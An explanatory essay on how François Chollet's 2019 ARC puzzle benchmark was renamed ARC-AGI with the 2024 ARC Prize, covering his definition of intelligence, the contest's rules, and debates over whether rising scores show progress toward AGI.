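# How Chollet's ARC benchmark became ARC-AGI with the 2024 ARC Prize

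## What the 2019 ARC benchmark was and what Chollet claimed for it

In June 2024 the AI researcher François Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched a competition called the ARC Prize and renamed Chollet's 2019 puzzle benchmark from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to ARC-AGI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that grew out of the competition, defines this in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) as a system's ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

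A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems to compare them. Chollet, then at Google and already known for Keras, a software library for building neural networks, published ARC in a long paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Most of the paper discusses what a test of machine intelligence should measure, and ARC comes near the end as a first attempt at such a test. On their website's *ARC-AGI Series* page, the ARC Prize organisers also use the name ARC-AGI for the 2019 paper, but Chollet wrote only of ARC at the time.

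### The puzzles

An ARC task shows the test-taker, human or machine, a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average. In each pair, an unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The test-taker then gets one more input grid, or occasionally two or three, and must draw the missing output for each. Grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30, in ten colours including the background. The test-taker must also work out the size of the output, and one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. The format somewhat resembles Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test from the 1930s.

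The public task 0ca9ddb6 has three demonstrations, all on nearly empty nine-by-nine grids. geometor's *004 • History*, an online log of a program's attempt at the task, gives them as rows of numbers, so anyone can check the rule cell by cell. The first input has one red cell and one blue cell. The output keeps both and adds a yellow cell at each of the red cell's four corners and an orange cell on each of the blue cell's four sides. The second input has two red cells, two blue cells and a light blue cell in the top row. The red and blue cells gain the same surroundings, and the light blue cell gains nothing. In the third demonstration, a magenta cell also gains nothing. So the rule is yellow on the diagonals of red, orange on the sides of blue, and no change around other colours. Only the demonstrations connect red with yellow, and the test-taker has to guess from two cases that other colours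 gain nothing.

Chollet wanted the tasks to require only Core Knowledge, a term from developmental psychology for the notions that humans seem to have from birth or soon after and largely share with other animals. People expect objects to hold together, to continue existing when hidden, and to affect one another by contact. They expect some objects to pursue goals. They can also compare and add small numbers, and they grasp simple geometry such as inside and outside. In ARC, the test-taker might have to clean noise off a shape, extend a line until it bounces off an obstacle, or find the figure that appears most often, with quantities below about ten. Goals matter least because the grids don't show time passing, though many pairs look like the start and end of a deliberate action. Chollet excluded words, arrows and pictures of real things because people have to learn them.

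The 2019 benchmark had 1,000 tasks, 400 for training and 600 for evaluation. Chollet published the training tasks and 400 of the evaluation tasks, and kept the other 200 private. The figure of 800 tasks in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* matches the public tasks alone. A test-taker had three attempts at each test grid, to allow for slightly ambiguous tasks and mistakes in filling in the cells. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the organisers' technical report on that year's competition, gives the limit as two attempts. By then, the hidden tasks formed two sets of 100, a private one for the competition and a "semi-private" one, added in mid-2024, for testing commercial models. Scores under the old and new rules are therefore not exactly comparable.

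The early evidence that people could solve the tasks was limited. Three people with high IQs worked on them separately, and each task was solved by at least one of them. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the successor benchmark, reported that two people had scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks, and listed the lack of a proper human baseline among the original benchmark's flaws.

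### Skill and intelligence

The puzzles are odd because Chollet thought the usual tests measured the wrong thing. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers found that they had learned little beyond how to build a chess program. Skill at chess is a fair sign of intelligence in people, because nobody is born knowing the game and a strong player must have learned it with a general ability that is useful for other things too. A machine's developers, however, can "buy" skill by writing in the knowledge or supplying more and more training data, neither of which makes the machine better at coping with something new.

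Chollet imagines a lookup table that stores past situations and responds to a new one with the action that went with the most similar old one. It barely generalizes, yet with unlimited data it could master any video game. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, was a real case. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but within days of the public being able to play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

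Chollet therefore concluded that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is itself to learn new skills across a broad range. ARC was his attempt to build such a task. Every puzzle is different, and a system's developers have not seen the hidden ones, so in principle neither they nor the system can prepare for them.

### The definition and its formula

Chollet accordingly defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks: how much skill a system gets out of what it knew at the start and what it has experienced since, with more credit where the task demands more adaptation. In simplified form:

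intelligence = average over tasks of [ value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) ]

Skill is the level of performance that counts as solving the task. Value is a weight for how much people care about the task, and for human-like intelligence it would be zero on tasks unrelated to human life. The full formula also weights each result by the probability that the system reaches the required skill level, so a learner that succeeds only some of the time scores lower.

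For the other quantities, Chollet used a measure from algorithmic information theory, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. In the shortest program that solves the task, priors are the share that the system already has before training, and experience is the share that the training data supply. Experience is added up step by step, counting only information that is relevant and new to the learner. If a slow learner needs the same lesson again, it is counted again.

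Generalization difficulty is the share of a task's solution that is still missing given the system's starting knowledge and the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly. In Chollet's example, a point on a line at −0.75 is labeled "false" and a point at 0.15 is labeled "true". Roughly the shortest rule that fits both is "greater than zero", but it mislabels a new point at −0.1, whose correct label is "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one would have labeled it correctly. If the shortest training rule also works on new cases, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to a system's measured intelligence, however well the system does on it.

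For example, suppose two systems, A and B, both solve a task completely, so skill and value are 1 for each. Both start with a fifth of the solution (priors of 0.2), and half of the solution lies beyond both their starting knowledge and the training examples (a generalization difficulty of 0.5). A learns the remaining 0.3 in one pass through the examples, so its experience is 0.3. B needs six passes, so its experience is 1.8. A's result is 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 1, and B's is 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 1.8) = 0.25. By this measure, A is four times as intelligent as B, although they are equally skilled. If B's developer had built in the finished solution, the generalization difficulty and B's result would both have been zero.

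An ARC score is the fraction of evaluation tasks solved, with none of this arithmetic, so A and B would get the same score. Chollet meant to hold the bottom half of the formula roughly steady by giving everyone the same few demonstrations, requiring only a short list of knowledge, and using tasks that developers could not easily produce in bulk. The last of these conditions has since weakened. A model can now invent ARC-like tasks, solve them, check the answers and train on the results in a loop, up to millions of tasks. The foundation wrote in *ARC-AGI-3* that it believes leading models have been trained this way, whether or not their developers intended it.

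The formula itself has a more basic problem. In *On a measure of intelligence*, a column written as a dialogue, Gurevich (2024) accepted efficient learning as a manifestation of intelligence, though probably not all of it, but criticized the mathematics. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Theorists usually disregard this because changing the language changes the lengths by at most a constant, but generalization difficulty is a ratio, and adding a constant to both lengths can change it greatly. In Gurevich's example, the two lengths are 1 and 100, so the difficulty is 1/100. In a language that makes both a million longer, the difficulty is almost 1, at the other end of the scale. Also, no program can compute these lengths in general, or even approximate them to within a fixed error.

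Gurevich did not think this mattered much, because in practice the approach does not rely on the formalism. He seems right, since Chollet disclaimed any "one true" definition and offered the formula as a guide for research, and people would have to find a computable approximation of it. A question from Leslie Valiant, a Turing Award winner whom Gurevich consulted, is harder to dismiss. Valiant granted that Chollet has a model and asked what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to.

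### Which kind of generality ARC measures

Chollet also ranked systems by how well they handle situations unlike those they have already encountered. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by checking every possible position does not generalize at all. Local generalization is the ability to handle new examples of a known task, as when an image classifier trained on many photographs tells cats from dogs in new ones. Broad generalization covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations that the system's makers did not foresee. A household robot that could enter a stranger's kitchen and make a cup of coffee would have it. Extreme generalization is the open-ended ability to handle entirely new tasks, across many domains, that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Humans, and possibly some other animals, were the only examples. Chollet thought that even the most advanced AI of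 2019 had arguably not reached the broad level.

In this scheme "general intelligence" means the extreme kind, but Chollet wrote that ARC tests the broad kind, not the local or the extreme. He is less precise elsewhere in the paper. In the abstract he describes ARC as measuring a human-like "general fluid intelligence" (the ability to reason about new problems, as distinct from stored knowledge), and in the chapter on the benchmark he introduces it as a test for the general intelligence that the formula defines. The narrower description fits better because the tasks, though varied, are all small, static grid puzzles. On Chollet's scale, a perfect score would therefore be evidence for the level below general intelligence.

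Chollet was also wary of the phrase "artificial general intelligence". He compared human intelligence with physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb mountains, but would die almost anywhere in the universe other than Earth. The human mind is likewise general only within a range. He therefore considered it "conceptually unsound" to aim for AGI in the sense of a universal intelligence. He thought it made sense to build systems that cover the human range of tasks and to compare their efficiency with that of people.

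### The claims and the admitted weaknesses

Chollet wrote that ARC can be seen as a benchmark for general AI, a benchmark for program synthesis, or a psychometric intelligence test. Program synthesis means automatically writing programs from a specification, often a few example inputs and outputs. Chollet thought researchers trying to solve ARC would do best to treat it as a program synthesis benchmark. He sketched a solver that has Core Knowledge built into a special programming language, generates candidate programs for each task, and submits the outputs of the best three.

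Chollet's larger claim was that if a solver reached human level on ARC, people could program an AI from a few demonstrations to do a wide range of tasks that normally take human-like fluid intelligence. He reasoned that people's scores on intelligence tests, which ARC resembles, predict their success at cognitive tasks in general, and that a solver with the same basic knowledge as humans should be useful for much the same range of tasks. He called these claims "highly speculative", said they might prove entirely wrong, and recalled the psychologist Allen Newell's hope in 1973 that progress on chess would carry over to broad cognitive abilities.

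The comparison with chess is apt because the first reason has the same weakness. Test scores predict other abilities in humans, but Chollet had just argued at length that they don't in machines, which can reach a score without the abilities a person would need. The claim therefore depends on ARC having no shortcuts, which Chollet could not guarantee. A thousand tasks might overlap enough for some unintelligent strategy to work, and the plan was to expose any such strategy through public competitions. The first competition, in 2020, did so to a considerable degree. Chollet and colleagues later reported that its entries had together solved 49% of the private tasks. Most of the successful entries were variations on brute-force search.

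Chollet listed other weaknesses in 2019. Nobody had measured how much generalization the tasks demand. Scoring was all or nothing. A better test might let the test-taker keep asking for new examples and count how many it needed, which would come closer to the formula. Psychologists had not settled what knowledge is innate, and ARC might not capture it faithfully.

Chollet's most serious admission was that the test's validity "is not established", meaning that performance on it had not been shown to predict performance on anything else. Validity comes first in his own list of what an ideal intelligence benchmark should have. To look for it, Chollet proposed large statistical studies of human test-takers and, once machines could solve ARC, checking whether the ones that did well were also useful at real tasks.

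## The June 2024 prize launch and the change of name

After the 2020 competition, Chollet and Lab42, a Swiss AI research nonprofit, held another in 2022 and continued it in 2023. In its history of the benchmark, ARC Prize counts 118 teams in 2022 and more than 265 in 2023. The best score on the private tasks rose only from about 20% to 34% in four years, and most people in AI still gave ARC little attention.

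### How the prize came about

Mike Knoop co-founded Zapier, whose software automates routine work across other companies' apps. On the day of the launch, Patel interviewed Knoop and Chollet for a podcast (*Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*, 2024), and Knoop explained how the prize came about. He had found Chollet's paper during the pandemic and set it aside. In January 2022 he read a paper on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The results surprised him so much that he gave up his executive role to do AI research.

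When Knoop looked at ARC again, he expected scores to have reached human level, as they had on other benchmarks, but they had hardly risen. He spent a year asking people about it, and very few knew it existed. Early in 2024 he visited Chollet, showed him some ideas for solving the puzzles, and asked why the benchmark wasn't better known. Chollet answered that researchers take up a benchmark once somebody has made progress on it, and existing methods had made very little on ARC.

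Knoop then recruited Greg Kamradt to help run a competition. Kamradt recalls in *How the cofounder of Zapier recruited me to run a $1M AI competition* (2024) that they modelled it on the Scroll Prize, which had paid people to decipher Roman scrolls buried by Vesuvius. Knoop put in $1 million of his own money, and the contest opened on 11 June 2024.

### The terms

The organisers offered $500,000 to the first team whose program solved at least 85% of the 100 private tasks. They set aside another $100,000 for that year's entrants even if nobody reached the target, half for the highest scores and half for the best paper. Knoop did not expect anyone to win the grand prize in 2024, and nobody did.

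Accounts differ on the size of the grand prize because the organisers raised it during the contest. It was still $500,000 about two months after the launch, when the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell described it in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* (2024). At some point after 19 September, the ARC Prize homepage advertised $600,000, and *ARC Prize 2024* gives the same figure. The reason for the increase is unclear. The organisers added another $100,000 for 2025.

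The 85% target had a weak basis. At the launch, the organisers presented it as the average human score, but published research had tested people only on the public training tasks, which are easier than the evaluation tasks. In the study that Mitchell connects with the target, a team at New York University gave forty training tasks to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid jobs, who got about 84% right on average. The day after the launch, ARC Prize (2024) admitted the mistake, corrected the website and called the target "somewhat arbitrary". The organisers had also considered 95% to 100%, but chose 85% as high enough to count the benchmark as solved and low enough to allow for faults in it. Nobody had measured the average person's score on the private tasks, so a program could win the money by reaching 85% without being shown to match the average person.

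Entries ran on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, for up to 12 hours on a single P100 graphics processor. That allowed about seven minutes a task, on a chip that Patel estimated had roughly a tenth of the power of a leading one. The organisers defended the limit by citing their definition of AGI, which requires a system to learn efficiently. They said that without a limit, a program could find the answers by brute-force search. Later that month, ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* added that this would not be very expensive for anyone with a data centre.

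By the organisers' own account, solving the puzzles was evidence of general intelligence only if the solver was also efficient, and the contest rules had to ensure efficiency because the puzzles could not. This is a large concession for a benchmark with AGI in its name. The rules ensured efficiency only roughly. They limited hardware during the test, but Chollet's formula divides by prior knowledge and experience, which such a limit does not directly restrict. The leading team, MindsAI, had trained its language model beforehand on millions of generated ARC-like tasks. Chollet contrasted this with a five-year-old who has never seen such a puzzle.

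Entries also had no internet access, which made cheating harder and kept the private tasks from leaking. This excluded commercial models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which run on their owners' servers, but allowed models that a team could download, such as Meta's Llama 3. The most common complaint about the contest was that it restricted computing power and internet access. On 27 June the organisers opened a second leaderboard for results on the public tasks. It offered no prizes, but it allowed commercial models and limited cost to $10,000 instead of limiting computing power. To check the scores, the organisers ran the same programs on the semi-private tasks.

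Anyone who wanted prize money had to put their methods and code in the public domain. If somebody solved the benchmark in private, the contest would continue until someone reproduced the result openly. Knoop planned to hold the contest every year and spread the best methods each winter, so that all teams could start the next round from the same level.

### The reason for the new name and its date

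*ARC Prize 2024* gives one reason for renaming the benchmark, to avoid "name collisions with other AI benchmarks". The obvious collision was with the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, also known as ARC, a set of multiple-choice school science questions from the Allen Institute for AI. AI companies often reported scores on it when they released new models.

The shared name caused some confusion. When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, a member of an online forum was puzzled to see language models scoring above 90% on "ARC", because they had understood that such models did badly on it. Those scores were for the science questions. On Chollet's public evaluation tasks, the organisers had just measured GPT-4o at 9% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 21%. Chollet's puzzles had already been renamed ARC-AGI, but most people still called them ARC in conversation, and the science questions were still named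 ARC too.

The name changed shortly before the launch. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, Chollet had created the code repository for the tasks in November 2019, and it was earlier named "arc". By 3 June 2024, eight days before the launch, the repository's introductory page was titled *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence (ARC-AGI)*. The organisers were writing "ARC-AGI-1" by 6 December 2024, when ARC Prize (2024) announced the winners of the first contest. They did not announce the successor, ARC-AGI-2, until 24 March 2025.

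The organisers now use the new names for the whole history of the benchmark, and ARC Prize credits even the long form of the name to the 2019 paper. Its timeline lists the 2020 competition as the first "ARC-AGI competition", and its *Make AGI Progress, Win Prizes* describes the 2024 contest as one to solve ARC-AGI-1. Journalists have done the same; TechCrunch's *A test for AGI is closer to being solved* (2024) says Chollet introduced "ARC-AGI" in 2019. Using one name for one set of tasks is convenient, but readers could easily conclude that Chollet named the test after AGI from the start.

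### The case for a test of AGI

The clash with the science questions was a reason to rename the benchmark, but it does not explain why the organisers chose "AGI". They did, however, argue at length that the benchmark measured AGI and that the field needed such a measure.

Four weeks into the contest, Knoop discussed how to define AGI in *The ARC Prize*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. He said that some people think AGI can't be defined, and that others follow OpenAI in defining it as a system that outperforms humans at most economically useful work. He thought that was a good goal, but one that narrow AI could reach. Like Chollet, he distinguished skill from intelligence. Engineers had to start again for each game that AI mastered, he said, whereas he could teach his host an unfamiliar card game in a few hours. He believed ARC was the only benchmark designed to measure that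 ability to learn.

Knoop made the same claim in his launch post, *ARC Prize* (2024), with the qualification "to our knowledge". On its homepage that autumn, ARC Prize dropped the qualification and called the benchmark "the only formal benchmark of AGI". It also labeled the economic definition "consensus but wrong".

The word "only" depends on accepting Chollet's definition. People who define AGI by economic value would test systems on real work and would not consider ARC a benchmark of AGI. "Formal" is doubtful even on Chollet's own terms, because his definition includes a formula that is not used to calculate ARC scores.

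The homepage also carried the headline that progress toward AGI had "stalled". Knoop's main evidence was that ARC scores had risen slowly, while scores on other benchmarks reached human level faster and faster. This evidence persuades only those who already accept that ARC measures AGI. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, disagreed that progress had stalled. He had used language models intensively for three years and thought their gains in reasoning were unmistakable, although he agreed that their trouble with ARC's puzzles seemed important.

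Knoop and Chollet blamed the stall on how AI research had changed. Chollet told Patel that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were "more of an off-ramp on the path to AGI" and were absorbing nearly all the money and attention. He remembered 2015 and 2016 as a time when far fewer people worked on AI but tried a wider range of ideas. He also complained that the leading companies no longer published their research, and estimated that OpenAI had set AGI back by perhaps five to ten years. He gave no calculation for this figure, which is best read as a measure of his frustration. Knoop also objected to the secrecy, saying that the reports on GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had left out the technical details, even though open research had produced the transformer, the design on which such models are built.

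The organisers said the public-domain rule was meant to counter closed research. In his launch post, Knoop said he wanted more people working on AGI "vs tinkering with LLMs". He hoped an outsider would find the new idea. He also wanted to give the public a "popular, objective measure of AGI progress", so that people could judge for themselves how close AGI was.

The contest made the benchmark popular, drawing 17,789 entries from 1,430 teams. In January 2025 ARC Prize (2025) described it as "relatively obscure" before the prize and said that nearly everyone in technology had now heard of the benchmark. The organisers credited this to their tests of OpenAI's o3, which had scored far above earlier models in December 2024. The prize money must have helped too, so it is hard to tell how much the new name contributed.

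### Whether the name fits

Mitchell calls herself a big fan of the benchmark but was "not a fan" of what she called its rebranding. She dislikes the term AGI and doubted that solving the puzzles would necessarily lead to AGI. After the o3 result, a VentureBeat article, *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*, called the name "misleading" and reported, without saying who, that some people had equated the benchmark with solving AGI.

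Adding Chollet's surname or the word "grid" would have distinguished the puzzles from the science questions just as well, so the organisers' stated reason for the new name does not resolve these objections. The suffix "AGI" also does not match the original design, because Chollet aimed ARC one level below general intelligence.

The best defence of the name is that Chollet had already described ARC as a benchmark for general AI in his 2019 paper, so the organisers did not invent the connection in 2024. They kept his sentence in the code repository, just below the new title. However, the sentence described ARC in three ways, and the new name reflects only one of them.

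The full name is easier to defend than the abbreviation. A corpus "for" AGI could be a tool for people trying to build it, and Chollet told Patel that he meant the puzzles to be a source of inspiration as well as a measure. "ARC-AGI" drops the "for", so news that a program has beaten ARC-AGI can sound like news that AGI has arrived. Kamradt wrote in October 2024, while he was helping to run the contest, that a solution to the benchmark "won't be proper AGI", but the name doesn't make that clear.

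## Does a higher score mean progress toward AGI?

The organisers' case for reading ARC scores as progress toward AGI comes down to four steps:

1. General intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently.
2. Nobody can prepare for ARC's hidden tasks, because every task follows a different logic.
3. A system therefore has to learn something new during the test in order to solve them.
4. So scores rise as AI becomes more general, and flat scores mean that progress toward AGI has stalled.

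In *ARC Prize 2024*, the organisers applied this reasoning to the years before the contest and attributed the flat scores to a "lack of progress towards AGI". They argued that bigger models had become better at tasks with plenty of training data but hardly more general. Reading the scores this way also assumes that nothing else affects them much, though effort, computing power and the ability to read a grid all might.

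### Rival definitions of AGI

People who define AGI differently can reject the argument from the start. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) sorted prominent definitions of AGI by what each counts as an achievement and checked whether each would support the claim that the AI of 2024 and 2025 was already AGI.

| What counts | Example | Was the AI of 2024–2025 AGI? |
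|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Beating an educated adult at many cognitive tasks | Possibly, depending on the tasks |
| Economic value | OpenAI's charter: doing most paid work better than people | Undecided without evidence of jobs replaced |
| A place on a scale | Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" | No, only "Emerging" |
| A full psychometric profile | Matching a well-educated adult in every main cognitive ability | No, mainly because of poor long-term memory |
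| Efficient learning | Chollet's definition, tested with ARC | No, with a best contest score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2 |

The 24% comes from an entry that ran on limited hardware, and it no longer reflects what the best AI can do. By early 2026 a commercial model had reached 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, according to Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues' *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of 82 approaches to the benchmarks.

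Because these definitions measure different things, people who use different ones can disagree about how much progress was made in the same years, and more evidence about the models would not settle the disagreement. Someone who counts task performance or paid work would see fast progress between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4o in 2024, while someone who counts efficient learning, and trusts ARC to measure it, would see very little.

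Every definition of AGI has critics. Those who define it by performance can pick favourable tasks. Economic value is a poor guide to cognition because a machine may replace a worker just by being cheaper. Psychologists have validated their tests on people, but it is unclear whether the tests measure the same abilities in machines. Aguilera Briones rated the learning-efficiency definition highly because it has a concrete test and requires breadth, but also noted the criticism that ARC measures "aptitude at that puzzle class rather than general intelligence as such". Defenders answer that the puzzles are varied and easy for people, so a system that fails them has a real gap in its abilities.

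Aguilera Briones finds this answer reasonable. It is reasonable about failure, because a system that can't do puzzles ordinary people find easy is missing something. But it gives much less reason to treat a rising score as progress toward AGI, since the system may simply be getting better at grid puzzles.

### Whether entrants could prepare

The organisers themselves published much of the evidence that people can prepare for ARC. In 2020, brute-force programs together solved 49% of the private tasks. They tried combinations of ready-made operations, such as rotating a grid or cropping it to one shape, until one combination reproduced the demonstrations. The programmers who listed those operations had done much of the preparing. The organisers concluded that a large part of the benchmark "does not carry a useful signal towards AGI". In principle, the 2024 contest's top score of 55.5% could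 have come from solving those 49 tasks and only six or seven others.

A little information about the private tasks had also leaked through the scores. Four competitions had used the same 100 tasks and reported about 10,000 scores to entrants. If a team adds one operation to its program and its score rises from 30% to 31%, it learns that a hidden task probably uses that operation. The organisers called this a significant risk of overfitting, meaning that entrants fit their programs to the quirks of particular tasks. They planned larger hidden sets for the next version, one for running scores and another for the final result.

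Competitors could also train on artificial tasks. One public collection had 400,000 of them, and a separate program could produce endless new examples of the 400 training tasks. MindsAI, which got the top score, trained its model on the public evaluation tasks and on tasks it had generated.

The organisers replied, with good reason, that preparation alone did not produce high scores. No language model that stayed fixed during the test and predicted the output grid directly had scored above 11%. The leading language-model entries used test-time training, in which the program made variations of each new task's demonstrations and briefly trained the model on them before generating an answer. These entries therefore adapted to each task, but it is less clear how much they learned, since the organisers themselves described test-time training as a "shallow recombination" of a vast number of specialised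 building blocks that the model already had.

### A score without a budget

An ARC score leaves out the prior knowledge and experience in Chollet's formula, so a program trained on 400,000 artificial puzzles gets the same credit for a solution as one that has never seen a grid. The score also does not account for computing power, although the amount used can change the score a great deal.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, demonstrated this within about a week of the launch. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, 2024) describes his method. He gave GPT-4o each task as images and text, along with worked examples of careful reasoning, and had it write about 5,000 Python programs that might implement the rule. He picked the 12 most promising, showed GPT-4o what each one got wrong, and collected about 3,000 corrected versions. A majority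 vote among the programs that reproduced the demonstrations decided the answers.

This method solved 50% of a random sample of 100 public evaluation tasks. A colleague announced online that it had beaten the 34% record, but that record was for the private tasks, as Mitchell explained in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*. The organisers later ran a version of the method on the semi-private tasks, where it scored 43%. It wrote 2,048 programs per task, according to ARC Prize. GPT-4o scored 5% on the same semi-private tasks when it had to give the answer directly.

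Greenblatt also measured how more computing power affected the score. With a single type of prompt and no corrections, 1,024 programs per task gave a score of 30%, and 2,048 gave 34%. Each doubling added about three percentage points. He estimated that the full method would need about two million programs per task to reach 70%. The organisers guessed that a similar approach could reach the prize's target of 85% with about 100 million per task, at a cost of several million dollars for 100 tasks. They concluded that a score must now be attributed to a method together with its compute budget.

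The public leaderboard allowed about a thousand times as much computing power as the main contest, yet its best score was 53.6%, slightly below the 55.5% MindsAI scored in the contest. The organisers took this as a sign that better methods matter more than massive computing power.

ARC Prize has since begun plotting each score against the cost per task on its *ARC-AGI-1 Leaderboard*, and calls the relationship a key measure of "intelligence efficiency". This is a clear improvement, but the cost covers running a model and leaves out the earlier training of a large language model. A blog post by an independent developer, *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, points out that a company could train its model enough to make the hidden tasks familiar, and the chart would count none of that expense. Cost per task therefore falls short of the ratio Chollet defined, because it still leaves out prior knowledge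 and experience.

### Why the scores stayed flat

The best private score rose from about 20% to 33% or 34% in four years, then reached 55.5% by the time the contest closed in November 2024. A month later, ARC Prize (2024) said progress toward AGI was "no longer stalled", citing the contest, OpenAI's o1 and Google DeepMind's mathematics system AlphaProof. Greenblatt had written in June that progress "has not stalled", and expected larger models to solve ARC as they had solved other benchmarks.

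One explanation for the years of flat scores is that language models had a real limit. GPT-3 scored 0% on the public tasks, and four years later GPT-4o was still in single digits. Chollet argued that such models retrieve memorised patterns and learn nothing new while they run. Greenblatt thought his result made this hard to maintain, because reaching 50% on ARC seems to need at least a little learning during the test. He argued that picking the best of a few thousand programs hardly counts as learning, since a few thousand random Python programs would contain nothing useful. He concluded that GPT-4o itself must have learned something from the demonstrations, though far less well than a person would.

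Chollet's side could answer that the method succeeded mainly because of the search and the checking. The organisers listed Greenblatt's method among the new approaches that had restarted progress. Both readings fit the numbers, since GPT-4o on its own was very poor at the puzzles, but the search succeeded only because GPT-4o's guesses were often close.

Few people had worked on ARC before the 2024 prize. The three earlier contests offered $220,000 in total, while the 2024 contest offered over a million dollars. The record rose 22 points in five months that year, after rising 13 points in the previous four years. Greenblatt developed his GPT-4o method in six days. MindsAI set the record with a model from Salesforce's T5 series, an older and much smaller kind than GPT-4o, and with test-time training, which members of the team had been using since 2023. *Don’t throw the baby out with the bathwater*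 (2025), by team members Cole and Osman, defends deep learning as the most effective known strategy despite its usual low scores on ARC. The increased effort also brought more computing power, which Mitchell thought was largely why MindsAI had climbed from 34% to 43% by the summer.

A third possible explanation is that models have trouble reading the grids. Greenblatt found that GPT-4o could not extract the colours from pictures of grids larger than 12 by 12 and was bad even at 8 by 8. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tested this on three similar sets of visual puzzles. They had a model first describe each picture separately in words, so that it could not yet compare them, and then try to solve the puzzle with the descriptions available. Scores rose considerably. When the researchers read the models' reasoning, they traced about 80%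 of the failures to misperceived pictures.

This can't explain the whole record, because almost all ARC entries receive the grids as numbers. A brute-force program has the exact colour of every cell. But a language model receives those numbers as one long line, in which a cell and its neighbour below are far apart. The developer of the 67-cent system found that this matters. The system, a small network trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card, scores 44% on the public evaluation tasks. When the developer replaced its three-dimensional encoding of each cell's position with a one-dimensional one, the score fell to 24%.

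Lack of effort probably explains more of the slow progress on ARC than the organisers allowed, since a fairly old model and a technique from 2023 were enough to break the record. The slow progress still fits their claim that ARC needed new ideas, but it is weak evidence that AI as a whole had stopped becoming more general.

### Whether solvers use the intended rules

Mitchell valued ARC as a test of abstraction, and wasn't sure that Greenblatt's method involved any. She compared it with chess, where computers search through enormous numbers of moves while strong human players recognise the kind of position and search little. She also cited Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. With $500,000 at stake, people might find ways to raise the score that had nothing to do with abstraction. She suggested continually changing the hidden tasks.

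Her group had already built a simpler benchmark, ConceptARC, with 480 puzzles on 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each concept appears in many variations, so a solver that understands it should solve nearly all of them. According to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), people solved 91% of the puzzles, the winning program from the 2020 ARC contest solved 52%, and GPT-4 solved 25%.

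Two years later the best models had caught up with people. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked three of them to state each task's rule in words as well as draw the output. OpenAI's o3, given the grids as numbers, got about 76% right, against 73% for people on their first attempt. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or that the task designers had not intended, compared with about 7% of people's.

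In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by each colour's number, and removing the first two. That rule fits the demonstrations, but the numbers are arbitrary labels, and it gave the wrong answer on the test grid. When the puzzles were presented as pictures, the pattern reversed, and o3 got only 29% of the outputs right but stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles. Its score therefore understated its ability to abstract.

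The comparison is imperfect because people saw pictures while the models read numbers, and because the researchers couldn't classify about a fifth of the rules people gave for correct answers. Still, the gap is large, and it concerns what ARC is meant to test.

The group then asked whether a model that solves an ARC task can use the rule in other ways. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, gave five models the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and tested five skills on each:

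- writing a program that carries out the rule
- judging which of five new input-output pairs follow it
- inventing a new pair
- repairing a faulty pair
- working backwards from an output to a possible input

The models solved 63% to 89% of the tasks on the ordinary test but passed all five of the other tests on only 21% to 58%, a drop of 25 to 52 points. On 50 new tasks that the researchers wrote, the models scored 17% to 64% on the ordinary test and passed all five of the others on 1% to 8%. The order of the models also changed. Kimi K2.5 was the weakest on the ordinary test, 24 points behind Claude Opus 4.6, but roughly matched it on the full set of skills.

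The researchers acknowledge that part of the drop occurs because passing five tests is harder than passing one. They checked this on 20 tasks where OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had passed every test. The model failed at least once 25.5% of the time when given five different tests, and 20.2% of the time when given one kind of test five times. Using different tests therefore exposes more failures, but most of these failures come from the model's unreliability. The study also has no human scores for the five skills, and it ran the models mostly at low reasoning effort.

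Its detailed counts show that even when a model had written a program that handled all of a task's original examples correctly, the new example it invented broke the task's rule about one time in six. A person who could write the program would presumably make this mistake less often.

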